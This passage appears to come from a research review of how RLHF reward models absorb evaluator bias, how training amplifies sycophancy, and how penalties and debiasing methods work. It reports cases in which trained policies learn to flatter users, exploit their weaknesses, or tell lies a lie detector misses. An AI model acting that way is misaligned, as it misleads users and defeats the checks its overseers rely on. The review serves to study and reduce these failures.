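The first score shows that a failure lowers the score by 1. Adding that 1 back to the second score gives 1, so Python alone is worth 1. The third score is the average of 1 and the unknown value of a quiet success, so that value must be 6. This calculation assumes that value to the evaluator adds up from step to step.

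Lang and colleagues tested the idea with simulated evaluators in four versions of these two examples. Ordinary RLHF never found the best policy. A version that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs found it in three, although they attribute one of those successes to luck because some ambiguity remained. The method had the evaluator's exact choice probabilities and beliefs, so the results test the theory more than they show how well the method would work in practice.

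In practice, developers would know B only roughly. Lang and colleagues prove that when the ambiguity is zero, a small enough error in B causes only a limited error in the inferred returns. But the limit depends on how clearly the evaluator's beliefs separate the possible returns. If two sets of returns lead to nearly the same approvals, a small error in B could still cause a large error in the inferred returns.

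### Beliefs about features

In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) describe an evaluator who notices a few features and values each one. This is more realistic than assuming that people give probabilities to every possible sequence of events on a computer. An answer's true value is the sum of the features it has, each weighted by how much the evaluator cares about it. Its approval score is the same sum over the features the evaluator believes it has.

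One of their examples is code with a security flaw. In this simplified version, with invented numbers, the evaluator values working code at 2 and a security flaw at −3.

| Program | Features it has | Features the evaluator sees | Approval score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Works, has a flaw | Works | 2 | −1 |
| Second | Works, has a flaw | Works, has a flaw | −1 | −1 |

If evaluators never notice a flaw, their approvals give no information about how they feel about flaws, and a developer could infer that evaluators like them. Adding the second program solves this. The gap between the two approval scores is −3, which must be the value of a flaw. The developer can then correct the first program's score from 2 to −1, even though its evaluator never noticed the flaw.

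Lang and Forré generalise this to a condition they call completeness. Completeness holds if each possible answer's true features are a weighted combination of feature sets that evaluators believed they saw. Evaluators can therefore misjudge many answers, provided that every feature that matters affects their judgement somewhere and the developer knows where.

That last requirement is hard to meet because the developer has to know that the first program contains a flaw and that the evaluator missed it, which means inspecting the code better than the evaluator did. The choice of features matters too. Lang and Forré note that a single feature called "goodness" can always explain everything, but to use it, the developer would have to already know how good each answer is.

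Prior knowledge can replace some of the missing evidence. In another example, a robot hand moves around a two-by-two grid and earns a reward for pressing a button. The evaluator sees the grid only from below, so can't distinguish some positions from their mirror images. If mirrored positions could have different values, the evaluator's approvals would leave the reward ambiguous. The ambiguity disappears if the developer assumes that the evaluator doesn't care whether the scene is mirrored and that only pressing can earn a reward.

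Developers will rarely know an evaluator's exact features, so Lang and Forré also show that a broader model can be enough. It must represent every combination of values and approvals that the true model allows, and still be complete. However, a broader model has at least as much ambiguity as the true one. They suggest building such models from the internal features of large AI models, since researchers have found that simple linear maps can translate some of these features into concepts that people understand. The proposal is preliminary, and they leave experiments to later work.

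A model of evaluators' mistakes could also make manipulation easier. Gorman and Armstrong simulated a system that recommends one of 1,000 videos to a user each day. The chance that the user watched the whole video was

e^(−(distance from preferences)² − (distance from irrational weaknesses)²)

so, much like r, the exponent was a sum of a part that reflected what the user wanted and a part that did not. A system that knew both and tried to maximise viewing got users to finish about 77% of videos, but left them worse off than if they had done something else. A system that simply chose the video that best fitted the user's preferences managed only about 46%, but users benefited. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that AI systems should learn people's values directly instead of learning their biases first. The users were artificial, and the harm depended on how the simulation valued their time. Still,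 a developer who has estimated b can subtract it from the reward or maximise it, and the estimate is equally useful for both.

### Four ways to break the tie

Developers without a full model of evaluators' beliefs can still rule out some choices of c by adding information. The first option is to name a feature that should not count as quality, such as agreement with the user. They then estimate how much that feature raises approval when other features are equal, and assign the effect to b. Penalties for sycophancy rely on this kind of information. This method wrongly assigns to b any real value the feature has, such as warmth that helps a nervous speaker, and leaves the effects of unnamed features in q.

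Developers can also use counterfactual pairs, which are answers that differ in persuasiveness but not in quality. The plain right and polished right answers in the opening example are such a pair if polish adds no quality. Their scores are 1 and 2.2, so polish contributes 1.2 to b. Subtracting 1.2 from the polished wrong answer's score leaves 0, which is below the plain right answer's score. This assumes that polish raises the scores of right and wrong answers equally. If it raises the scores of wrong answers more, the correction will be too small. Some methods for training reward models use such pairs to reduce the influence of style.

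Ground truth fixes q for the answers that have it. Suppose a test suite shows that the plain answer is one unit better than the polished wrong one, but evaluators score the plain answer 0.2 lower. The polished answer's persuasion component must then be 1.2 higher. To use this result on untested answers, a developer needs a rule linking persuasion to visible features of those answers. Methods that correct many cheap judgements with a few expensive ones also need such a rule. The developer must also convert test results into the same units as approval, because passing a test has no natural value on the Bradley-Terry scale.

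The remaining option is to change when or how people judge, for example by giving them more time, more evidence or a chance to see how the advice turned out. If q stays the same, the change in approval equals the change in b. Suppose hurried evaluators prefer the polished wrong answer 55% of the time, while careful ones prefer the plain right answer 73% of the time. On the Bradley-Terry scale, the polished answer leads by 0.2 among hurried evaluators and trails by 1 among careful ones, so hurry adds 1.2 to its advantage. This calculation assumes that both groups choose equally consistently, since random slips shrink the gaps. It also measures only the persuasion that careful judgement removes. If both groups share a misconception, its effect cancels out and the developer still counts it as quality.

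## When does training amplify agreement, and can a penalty stop it?

Training amplifies agreement with false beliefs when answers that agree with the user tend to score higher than answers that correct the user. In theory, subtracting the right penalty from the scores of agreeing answers prevents any increase, and penalties have reduced sycophancy in small experiments. But a penalty requires a detector of unwarranted agreement, and strong training can favour the kinds of agreement the detector misses.

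### From scores to behaviour

Shapira and colleagues begin with the ideal solution to RLHF from the opening section. For a given prompt, the trained policy gives an answer y the probability

π(y) = π_base(y) · e^(βr(y)) / Z

Here r is the score, β sets how strongly training favors high-scoring answers, and Z is the average of e^(βr) over answers from the starting policy, π_base.

Now let g be any measurable feature of an answer. Training changes its average by

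change in average g = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z

Cov is the covariance across the starting policy's answers, which is positive when answers with more of the feature tend to have higher scores. Training therefore makes whatever features high-scoring answers already have more common, whether or not those features caused the high scores.

For sycophancy, g is 1 if an answer agrees with a false belief and 0 if it corrects it. The formula then becomes

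change in agreement = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the share of starting answers that agree, m₁ is the average of e^(βr) among agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average among corrections.

Suppose a user thinks that muscle turns into fat without exercise, and 40% of the starting policy's answers agree. Every agreeing answer scores 1.0, every correction scores 0.5, and β is 1. Then m₁ = e¹ ≈ 2.72, m₀ = e^0.5 ≈ 1.65, and Z ≈ 0.4 × 2.72 + 0.6 × 1.65 ≈ 2.08. The change is 0.4 × 0.6 × (2.72 − 1.65) / 2.08 ≈ 0.12, so agreement rises from 40% to about 52%. With β = 5, it would reach 89%.

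The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when nearly all of a policy's starting answers correct the user. Shapira and colleagues conclude that training hardly makes such a policy more sycophantic, but this does not hold when training is strong. If only 1% of starting answers agree with the user, training with β = 1 raises that share to 1.6%, while β = 10 raises it to 60%.

When training is weak, the change simplifies to roughly β × p(1 − p) × the mean reward gap, which is the average score of agreeing answers minus the average score of corrections. The gap in the example is 0.5, so the result is again 0.12.

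Best-of-N follows a similar law, except that only the ranking of the answers matters. If U is the share of starting answers that score no higher than a given answer, and there are no ties, then

change in average g = N · Cov(g, U^(N−1))

In the muscle example, best-of-4 raises agreement to 87%.

### Rare answers with very high scores

The mean reward gap can predict the wrong direction when training is strong. As β grows, e^(βr) puts more weight on the highest scores, until a few top-scoring answers outweigh all the others.

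Shapira and colleagues show this with a case in which every agreeing answer scores 1, most corrections score 0 and a few corrections score very high. The table uses invented numbers for that case and for the reverse, in which every correction scores 1 and a few agreeing answers score very high. In both cases, 40% of starting answers agree. In the group with the exceptional answers, 5% score 3 and the rest score 0, for an average of 0.15.

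| Which group has the exceptional answers | Agreement at β = 1 | Agreement at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections | 48% | 19% |
| Agreeing answers | 32% | 66% |

The bottom row is worrying because a developer who checked the policy after light training would find that agreement had fallen from 40% to 32%, and might not expect further training to raise it to 66%.

The effect of best-of-N on agreement can also reverse as N grows. When the exceptional answers are corrections, best-of-4 raises agreement to 78%, but best-of-64 lowers it to 14% because 64 draws usually include at least one exceptional correction.

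### How evaluators create the gap

The mean reward gap comes from mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them. If evaluators choose the agreeing answer in a pair with probability P, the log-odds of that choice are ln(P / (1 − P)). Shapira and colleagues prove that if evaluators' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, the average of these log-odds over all mixed pairs has the same sign as the gap, and their proof shows that the two are equal. The gap of 0.5 in the muscle example would arise if evaluators chose the agreeing answer 62% of the time. At β = 10, that modest preference would raise agreement from 40% to 99%.

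A developer could therefore look for the problem by checking mixed pairs on prompts that contain false beliefs. Including equal numbers of prompts from each side of a debate would not fix it, because evaluators may favour agreement with whichever side the user takes.

The win rate of agreeing answers is not enough to predict how training will change agreement, because log-odds give heavy weight to lopsided defeats. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, while the other 10% are so fawning that they win only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of mixed pairs, but the mean log-odds gap is slightly negative (−0.09). Very weak training would lower agreement a little. At β = 1, however, agreement would rise from 40% to 47%, because training soon eliminates the fawning answers and makes the more appealing ones more common.

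Real evaluators may also make choices that no single set of scores can explain. A strong enough preference for agreement on mixed pairs still guarantees a positive gap, but with a weaker preference the gap can be negative. Shapira and colleagues construct an example with four answers in which the average log-odds are +0.32 but the fitted reward model's gap is −0.07.

### Gaps in public reward models

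Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions where the user had either added a tentative answer or challenged the model's previous answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections, following different hidden instructions. Three public reward models trained on human comparisons then scored the answers.

Agreeing answers had a higher average score than corrective answers on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models, although the largest had over ten times as many parameters as the smallest. On the remaining prompts, corrective answers scored higher, so optimisation should reduce sycophancy there.

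Differences in style may explain some of the measured gap. The researchers instructed the model to support the user in the agreeing answers, which may have made those answers warmer or more assertive, and they did not control for length or sentiment. Not every prompt contained a false belief, either. In one of three randomly chosen examples, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

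The researchers then sorted the prompts by whether the gap was positive or negative and applied best-of-N to ordinary answers from another model. As N grew, agreement rose on prompts with a positive gap and fell on those with a negative one. Because they used the same reward model to sort the prompts and pick the answers, some match between the gap and the change in agreement was almost inevitable. But the test shows that a gap measured on scripted answers can carry over to unscripted answers from a different model.

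The researchers also compared a public model before and after reinforcement learning and found more sycophancy afterwards. This was only one comparison, and the nine by Yang and colleagues had mixed results.

### Agreement under a correct reward

Agreement can also grow when the reward has no persuasion component. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) trained a very small language model to answer arithmetic questions with four options. Most versions of the training prompts included a hint, such as a note that another person had suggested D. The reward depended only on whether the answer was right.

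The training hints were right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. The researchers then tested each model with wrong hints. Models trained on hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong one. Changing the hint made almost no difference by the end for models whose training hints had been right 10% or 25% of the time.

A random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so a hint with that accuracy is useless. A hint that is right half the time beats guessing, so a model that struggles with arithmetic can earn more reward by following it. Training increased agreement because agreement was correlated with quality, even though nobody rewarded it for its own sake.

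Soubki and colleagues track this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait:

change in average trait = Cov(ω, trait)

Here ω is an answer's new probability divided by its old one. Setting ω to e^(βr)/Z gives Shapira and colleagues' theorem, so both results describe the same law, the equation for each small step of training and the theorem for the ideal end point. The covariances summed over training matched the measured change in hint-following to within 3.3 percentage points. The equation requires the policy from both before and after a step, so we can use it to explain a past change but not to forecast the next one. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces another framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

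Removing persuasion from the reward may therefore not be enough. The training prompts must also include enough cases in which the user is wrong, or the policy may learn to trust users too much. This matters less for a model that can reliably work out the answer, since it has little to gain from relying on the user's view.

### The smallest sufficient penalty

Shapira and colleagues ask which policy stays closest to the result of ordinary RLHF, measured by KL divergence, while agreeing with false beliefs no more often than the starting policy. They prove that there is exactly one. A developer can reach it by running ordinary RLHF after subtracting a penalty λ* from every answer that agrees with a false belief:

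λ* = (1/β) · ln(m₁ / m₀), or zero if this is negative

In the muscle example, m₁/m₀ is e^0.5 and β is 1, so λ* is 0.5. With this penalty, agreeing answers score 0.5, the same as corrections, and agreement returns to 40%. Every agreeing answer to a prompt gets the same penalty, so training still favours the clearer or more helpful ones among them.

The policy still agrees with the false belief 40% of the time, because the penalty only prevents an increase. Most of the sycophancy could remain, since Yang and colleagues found that their models were about as sycophantic before preference training as after it. To cut agreement to 10% in the example, a developer would need a penalty of about 2.3, which would move the policy further from ordinary RLHF.

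The right penalty can also depend on how strong training is. When a few agreeing answers have exceptional scores, as in the bottom row of the earlier table, λ* is zero at β = 1 and about 0.53 at β = 2. A penalty chosen during a trial run at β = 1 would therefore be too small for a full run at β = 2.

Calculating a separate λ for each prompt takes a lot of computation and may not work on new prompts, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs. This penalty keeps average agreement at its starting level, although agreement can still rise on some prompts and fall on others. They tested neither the per-prompt penalty nor the single one. They think lowering sycophancy is fairly easy with a reliable detector, but leave open whether their minimal penalty preserves more of the benefits of RLHF than cruder penalties do.

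Both versions require developers to identify which beliefs are false, using ground truth or careful judgement. Suppose a user states something true, 80% of starting answers agree, and agreeing answers again score 0.5 more than the others. Ordinary training at β = 1 would raise agreement to 87%. A penalty of 0.5 on all agreement would prevent this improvement and hold agreement at 80%.

### Penalties in practice

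Papadatos and Freedman (2024) describe an earlier and more practical version in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*. They trained a probe on a reward model's internal activity to give each answer a sycophancy score S, then replaced the reward R with R − λS.

Papadatos and Freedman trained the probe on about 400 labelled answers. Examples about contested opinions alone would have taught it to treat any agreement as sycophantic, so they added questions about whether a film review was positive or negative, and labelled an answer sycophantic only if it agreed with a user who was wrong. The finished probe classified 94% of held-out examples correctly. The researchers chose λ so that the penalty varied three quarters as much as the original reward across answers to the same prompt.

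In the main test, a language model commented on 300 poems, and the user said they liked the poem, said they disliked it, or gave no opinion. GPT-4 judged which comments were more positive. The researchers used best-of-N with up to 32 answers and the reward model UltraRM. As N grew, the comments depended more on the user's opinion under the original reward and less under the penalised reward.

A second reward model, Starling-RM, reduced sycophancy even without the penalty, and the penalty reduced it further. Papadatos and Freedman suggest that Starling-RM may have been less biased because it learned only from AI preferences or because it was too small to learn the bias.

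The probe was trained on feedback about other poems, so the test was similar to its training data. The researchers also did not measure whether the comments became less useful. Shapira and colleagues cite the experiment as support for a single penalty, but the researchers set λ based on how much the scores varied, not on m₁ and m₀, so it may not have been the smallest penalty that works.

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, detect sycophancy with an AI grader that removes the user's opinion from the prompt, gets a second answer and checks whether the model's judgement has changed. This method avoids penalising deserved praise, and nobody has to decide whether the user is right. It could still penalise a model for reasonably treating a knowledgeable user's opinion as evidence.

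The researchers built a reward from separate scores for 89 kinds of behaviour. They fitted the weights to rankings by AI models that had been told to follow the constitution Anthropic wrote for Claude, which discourages sycophancy. With Google's Gemma 3 as the judge, the fitted reward still gave sycophancy a positive weight. The researchers could see and correct this mistake because each weight applied to a named behaviour.

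They then trained three open models with 12 to 20 billion parameters, using different penalties. Each model rated a text out of five after the user said they liked or disliked it. Stronger penalties substantially reduced the difference between the two ratings for all three models. The penalties also worked for arguments, although the models were trained only on poems and mathematical solutions. Some difference remained even with strong penalties, partly because the grader sometimes gave the more sycophantic of two answers the lower sycophancy score.

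### Training against an imperfect detector

Neither experiment optimized very hard against its detector. Papadatos and Freedman selected from at most 32 answers, and Gaebler and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the best answers from a fixed pool. In reinforcement learning, the model keeps generating new answers, so it has many more chances to produce agreement that the penalty misses.

Suppose the detector in the muscle example catches 90% of the agreeing answers and the penalty is still 0.5. The agreeing answers it misses keep their score of 1.0.

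| | Starting policy | β = 2 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement the detector catches | 36% | 34% | 5% |
| Agreement the detector misses | 4% | 10% | 86% |
| All agreement | 40% | 44% | 91% |

At β = 10, a developer who relied on the detector would think agreement had fallen from 36% to 5%, when it had risen from 40% to 91%. A larger penalty would not help, because it applies only to answers the detector catches. A detector that caught 99% of agreeing answers would limit agreement to 62%. Less training pressure would also help, as the β = 2 column shows.

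Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied a similar problem with lies in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. They created about 65,000 prompts, each with a truthful answer and one that contradicted information in the prompt. A probe trained on 5% of the examples detected lies for simulated evaluators. The evaluators scored a truthful answer 1, a detected lie −1, and an undetected lie 2, so they would choose an undetected lie over the truth 73% of the time.

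With these values, lying increases the average reward only if the detector catches fewer than a third of lies. But a policy that explores can learn to tell the particular lies the detector misses. When the policy learned from its own new answers, it sometimes ended up lying more than 85% of the time while evading the detector. It became honest if the detector caught enough lies or the KL penalty was strong enough. Training on a fixed set of answers kept the rate of lying below 25% at realistic detection rates.

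These results concern plain contradictions, which are easier to define than sycophancy, and the starting models had already been trained to be honest. Still, they suggest that a sycophancy penalty's success on fixed sets of answers is weak evidence of how it would perform in full reinforcement learning. Developers who use such a penalty would need a separate check on agreement that is not used in training.

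### Rating answers to one's own prompts

Developers could also try to shrink the gap at its source by changing who gives the approval. Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons evaluators might favour agreement. An evaluator may find the agreeing answer kinder or more supportive, even without sharing the user's belief, or may share the belief and prefer the answer that confirms it.

The second reason explains their conjecture, from the opening section, that people are most biased when they rate answers to their own prompts. These raters always share the user's beliefs, so training on their ratings should produce more sycophantic reward models and policies than training on other people's.

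Training could widen a small difference between the two groups. Suppose strangers choose the agreeing answer on 55% of mixed pairs and the prompts' authors choose it on 62%. If 40% of starting answers agree and β is 5, training on the strangers' choices raises agreement to 64%, and training on the authors' choices raises it to 89%.

Nobody appears to have tested the conjecture directly, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Chatbot Arena's voters strongly prefer agreement, which fits the conjecture. But in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, endorsement raised ratings less when people discussed their own conflicts than when they imagined themselves in somebody else's. The tasks and the people also differed within each comparison, so neither isolates the effect of writing the prompt.

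Researchers could test this directly by showing the same mixed pairs to the prompt writers and to randomly chosen strangers, then comparing how often each group picked the agreeing answer. Asking the strangers what they believed would help separate the two explanations. If strangers who share the prompt writer's misconception are as biased as the prompt writer, a separate evaluator helps only when that person doesn't share it. One drawback of using strangers is that they know less about what the user wanted.

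## Can a reward model separate quality from length, style and flattery?

A reward model can learn to largely ignore formatting and stock phrases, and to depend less on length, usually with little loss of accuracy on general tests. Flattery is harder to separate from quality because agreeing with a user is often correct, so a reward model that stops rewarding agreement also gets worse at recognising good answers. Someone also has to identify each bias before a developer can remove it, because approvals alone cannot show which part of a score reflects quality.

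### Two scores instead of one

Length is the easiest case because a program can count the words in an answer. Evaluators tend to prefer longer answers, so reward models learn to prefer them too, and policies then learn to pad. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, built a reward model that outputs two numbers, a quality score r_Q and a length score r_L. It uses their sum to predict evaluators' choices:

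P(A over B) = σ([r_Q(A) + r_L(A)] − [r_Q(B) + r_L(B)])

This has the same form as r = q + b, and comparisons would fit equally well however the model divided the total. Chen and colleagues therefore added a second loss:

|corr(r_Q, length)| − corr(r_L, length)

Here corr is the Pearson correlation across a batch of answers, which measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. The loss reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality score has no correlation with length and the length score has a correlation of 1 with length. Developers then discard the length score and train the policy on r_Q.

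The method almost eliminated the correlation between reward and length. Policies trained on r_Q also won more comparisons at a given length than policies trained on an ordinary reward model, even when the ordinary model had length penalties and more tuning. AI models judged most of these comparisons, and because they also favor long answers, the researchers had to compare policies at equal lengths.

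The second loss assumes that quality and length are unrelated, which is often false. Suppose three quarters of long answers are complete, compared with a quarter of short ones, and that a complete answer is worth 1 and an incomplete one 0. Average quality is then 0.75 for long answers and 0.25 for short ones, so removing the correlation means subtracting 0.5 from the score of every long answer. A long complete answer now scores 0.5 while an equally good short one scores 1, because half a point of real quality has been moved into the length score and discarded.

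Public chatbot rankings make a similar correction after people have voted. In 2024, Chatbot Arena's organisers introduced "style control", which adds style to the regression that ranks the models:

P(A over B) = σ(s_A − s_B + γ₁φ₁ + γ₂φ₂ + …)

Each s is a model's strength, and each φ is a difference in style between the two answers, such as length or the number of headings, lists and bold passages. The regression estimates the strengths and the style weights γ together, and the adjusted ranking uses only the strengths. Suppose model A beats model B 60% of the time, a gap of about 0.4 on the Bradley-Terry scale, and A's longer answers account for 0.3 of that. That leaves an adjusted gap of 0.1, which corresponds to a win rate of about 53%. If the longer answers won partly because they were more complete, the adjustment underrates model A.

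### Correcting a finished reward model

Efforts to remove length bias can produce the opposite bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five public reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer (about 184 words), a correct answer (about 171 words) and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words on average). The table shows how often each reward model preferred the correct answer to the wrong one.

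| Reward model | Short correct answer | Padded correct answer | Padded, after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (an older model) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The older model could not distinguish correct answers from wrong ones and gave the longer answer a higher score. The four newer ones, whose developers had curated their training data to remove this bias, penalised padding so much that they often scored a wrong answer above a padded correct one. Rewriting may have introduced mistakes into some of the padded versions, but probably not enough to explain the AllenAI model's drop of 25 percentage points.

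The last column shows the effect of a correction that Fein and colleagues call mechanistic reward shaping. It changes the reward model's internal state just before the final layer turns that state into a score. The state is a long list of numbers, h. The researchers average h over padded answers, subtract its average over short answers to the same questions, and scale the difference to length one. The result is a direction, p, that roughly represents padding. They then replace each state with

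h − (p · h) p

where p · h measures how far h extends along p. On a map, this would be like deleting a location's north–south coordinate and keeping its east–west one. The method needs only a few hundred examples and no retraining.

The correction restored most of the lost accuracy for three of the newer models. It also removed the older model's preference for length, but that model then did no better than chance on padded answers too, because it had never learned to judge quality.

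On a general test of reward models, average accuracy fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. The researchers accepted any loss smaller than five points, which is a loose standard because about five points separate the top five models on that test's leaderboard. When the reward model chose the best of 64 answers to mathematics problems, the correction nearly eliminated the link between length and reward, but accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%.

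Fein and colleagues also found that reward models were strongly biased against expressions of uncertainty. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. Removing the hedging direction brought the average drop close to zero. Human evaluators have a similar weakness, since crowdworkers in a study by Hosking and colleagues overlooked more errors in assertive texts.

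The strength of a correction also matters. In another test, the researchers checked whether reward models preferred high stated confidence for questions they could answer and low confidence for others. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness was 0.35. It didn't change when the researchers removed half of the confidence signal, but it fell to 0.13 when they removed all of it and disappeared when they subtracted one and a half times the signal. Skywork-Qwen-8B did best with full removal, which raised its correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. A developer would therefore need to tune the correction for each reward model, using questions with known answers.

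### Changing one feature at a time

A correlation between length and reward does not prove bias, because longer answers may be better. The AllenAI model gave lower scores to padded answers in mathematics but higher scores to longer answers on the general test. To isolate the effect of one feature, researchers need counterfactual pairs, which are pairs of answers that differ only in that feature.

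Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, made such pairs for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They used a causal method called RATE, which has a language model rewrite each answer twice:

1. Rewrite the original answer to add the feature, for example by making it more agreeable to the user, and change nothing else.
2. Rewrite the result to remove the feature again.
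3. Score both rewrites and subtract the second score from the first.
4. Average the differences over many questions.

The second rewrite is necessary because a language model tends to make other changes too, such as fixing clumsy sentences. Suppose the original answer scores 1.0, the flattering rewrite 1.6 and the neutral second rewrite 1.4. Comparing the flattering rewrite with the original would suggest that flattery adds 0.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives 0.2, because both contain the tidier prose that accounts for the other 0.4. The method assumes that both rewrites introduce about the same side effects.

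Bharadwaj and colleagues showed 100 pairs of answers per feature to people and to four reward models trained on the same public preference data. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The researchers judged the vague answers themselves because those questions required expertise.

The reward models chose the longer version 60% of the time, while people chose it 34% of the time. They chose the version with more jargon about 48% of the time, compared with about 21% for people. The reward models agreed with people fairly well on formatting, and both usually preferred lists. Across all five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs.

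Some of the bias may come from small imbalances in the training data, which a reward model can turn into strong preferences. When only one of two answers in a sample of that data contained jargon, evaluators chose it 54.4% of the time. The figure for lists was 65.5%.

Reward models, however, chose the flattering version slightly less often than people, who chose it about half the time. Three AI models acting as judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose it 75% to 85% of the time. A developer who replaces human evaluators with AI judges could therefore increase the bias toward flattery.

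### Retraining on added pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct the reward models with more training pairs. They took existing comparisons in which neither answer had the feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. They then trained the reward model to prefer the original chosen answer to the altered rejected one. Each feature needed 500 to 1,000 added pairs.

Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and performance on a general test barely changed. The improvement came mainly from vagueness, where disagreement fell by 23 percentage points, and jargon, where it fell by 17. Disagreement rose for lists, from 12.6% to 17.3%, and for flattery, from 40.6% to 44.4%. With only 100 pairs per feature, neither increase is statistically distinguishable from zero.

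The researchers attribute the increases to overcorrection, since the reward models already rewarded flattery less than people did. The new pairs make this likely because the feature always appears in the worse answer. The reward model therefore learns to penalize the feature, when the aim was to teach it to ignore the feature. Adding the feature to an equal number of better answers would bring the model closer to ignoring it.

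The human judgements are also a weak standard for flattery. The reported agreement between the three judges implies that they were unanimous on only about 22% of the flattery pairs that had a clear majority, compared with the 25% expected if three people chose at random between two answers. Even a consistent majority would have measured only approval, which includes the persuasion component. The experiment therefore can't show whether a reward model that disagrees with people about flattery is closer to a careful judgement than they are.

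### Limiting what the score reveals

Pearson correlation detects only straight-line relationships. A reward that favours both very short and very long answers over medium ones can have no correlation with length and still depend on it heavily. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, use mutual information instead, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero only when the two are completely independent. Their goal is to

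maximise I(choice; answers) − λ · I(choice; bias)

where I is mutual information, "choice" is the reward model's prediction of which answer wins, and "bias" is a label such as "the first answer is longer". The ordinary training loss takes care of the first term. The second is difficult to calculate directly, so the researchers estimate an upper limit with a small classifier.

The classifier looks at the difference between the reward model's internal states for the two answers and tries to predict the bias label. The penalty is

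average ln(probability given to the true label) − average ln(probability given to a label drawn from the batch)

Suppose the pairs are split evenly between two labels. A classifier that gives the true label a probability of 0.9 produces a penalty of about 1.1, while one that gives each label a probability of 0.5 produces a penalty of 0. Training alternates between improving the classifier and adjusting the reward model so that the classifier fails. The reward model calculates its scores from the internal states, so if those states contain no information about the bias, the scores can't either. This guarantee depends on the classifier, because a weak one may fail even when the states still contain that information.

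The method worked well on formatting. Li and colleagues added false examples, in which a bold or list version beat a plain one, until they made up about 2% of the training pairs. An ordinary reward model trained on this data preferred the bold version of an otherwise identical answer 89% of the time and the list version 92.5% of the time. With the penalty, these rates were 51% and 52%. The penalty also raised accuracy on three parts of a general test but lowered it from 98.3% to 93.0% on the fourth.

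Length was harder to separate from reward, and the correlation between them fell only from 0.53 to 0.47. When a Llama model was trained on the new reward, its average score across nine tests rose from 62.8% to 66.2%, and its answers to a separate set of prompts became shorter. Most of the gain came from a single trivia test. Without it, the gain would have been about 0.9 percentage points.

### A planted "Yes, you are right."

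To test flattery, Li and colleagues inserted the phrase "Yes, you are right." into their training data. In one version, they added it to 40% of the examples, placing it in the chosen answer in 70% of those and in the rejected answer in the other 30%. The phrase was therefore a useful but unreliable clue to what evaluators preferred. They then measured how often each reward model identified the better answer, first with unaltered answers and then with the phrase added to the worse one.

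| Reward model | Unaltered | Phrase added to the worse answer | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.4% | 82.6% | 83.6% |
| InfoRM | 86.3% | 87.2% | 86.6% |
| Li and colleagues' method | 87.4% | 88.6% | 88.0% |

InfoRM is an earlier method that compresses the reward model's internal state without targeting a particular bias. The new method was the most accurate, but the phrase lowered even the ordinary reward model's accuracy by only 1.8 percentage points. Half of the new method's six-point lead in the second column was also present in the first, where no answer contained the phrase. A harder version, which altered 80% of the training examples, gives clearer evidence, because the phrase lowered the ordinary model's accuracy by 6.7 points and the new method's by 1.0.

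A reward model that ignored the phrase would be equally accurate with and without it. After training on data where the phrase appeared mostly in rejected answers, the new method's accuracy rose from 87.4% to 93.9% when the researchers added the phrase to the worse answer. The ordinary model's accuracy rose only 2.9 points. The new method's scores apparently still depended on the phrase, which it had learned to penalize.

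Even a perfect result would be weak evidence about natural flattery. The planted phrase is always the same four words, so a classifier can find it easily, and the researchers placed it without regard to whether the user was right. Natural flattery may be a gentle choice of words or an omitted objection, and it has no reliable label.

### Useful agreement

Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models favor answers that agree with the user. They added "I think the answer is…" to multiple-choice questions, with either a right or a wrong answer filled in. When the suggested answer was wrong and the reward model could otherwise get the question right, the five models favored the user's answer between 24% and 63% of the time. The newer models mostly did better than the old one, but the AllenAI model still favored the wrong answer 58% of the time.

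The researchers then removed the direction for agreement, as they had for padding. Two outcomes are worth separating: how often a wrong suggestion misled a reward model that was right without it, and how often a correct suggestion helped a model that was wrong without it.

| Average over five reward models and four sets of questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gave in to a wrong suggestion | 44% | 38% |
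| Benefited from a right suggestion | 51% | 27% |

The correction reduced harmful agreement by about six percentage points and useful agreement by 24. It would therefore do more harm than good unless harmful cases were more than about four times as common as useful ones. Results varied between models. On one set of questions, the AllenAI model gave in to wrong suggestions more often after the correction (89%, up from 76%) and benefited from correct ones far less often (28%, down from 96%).

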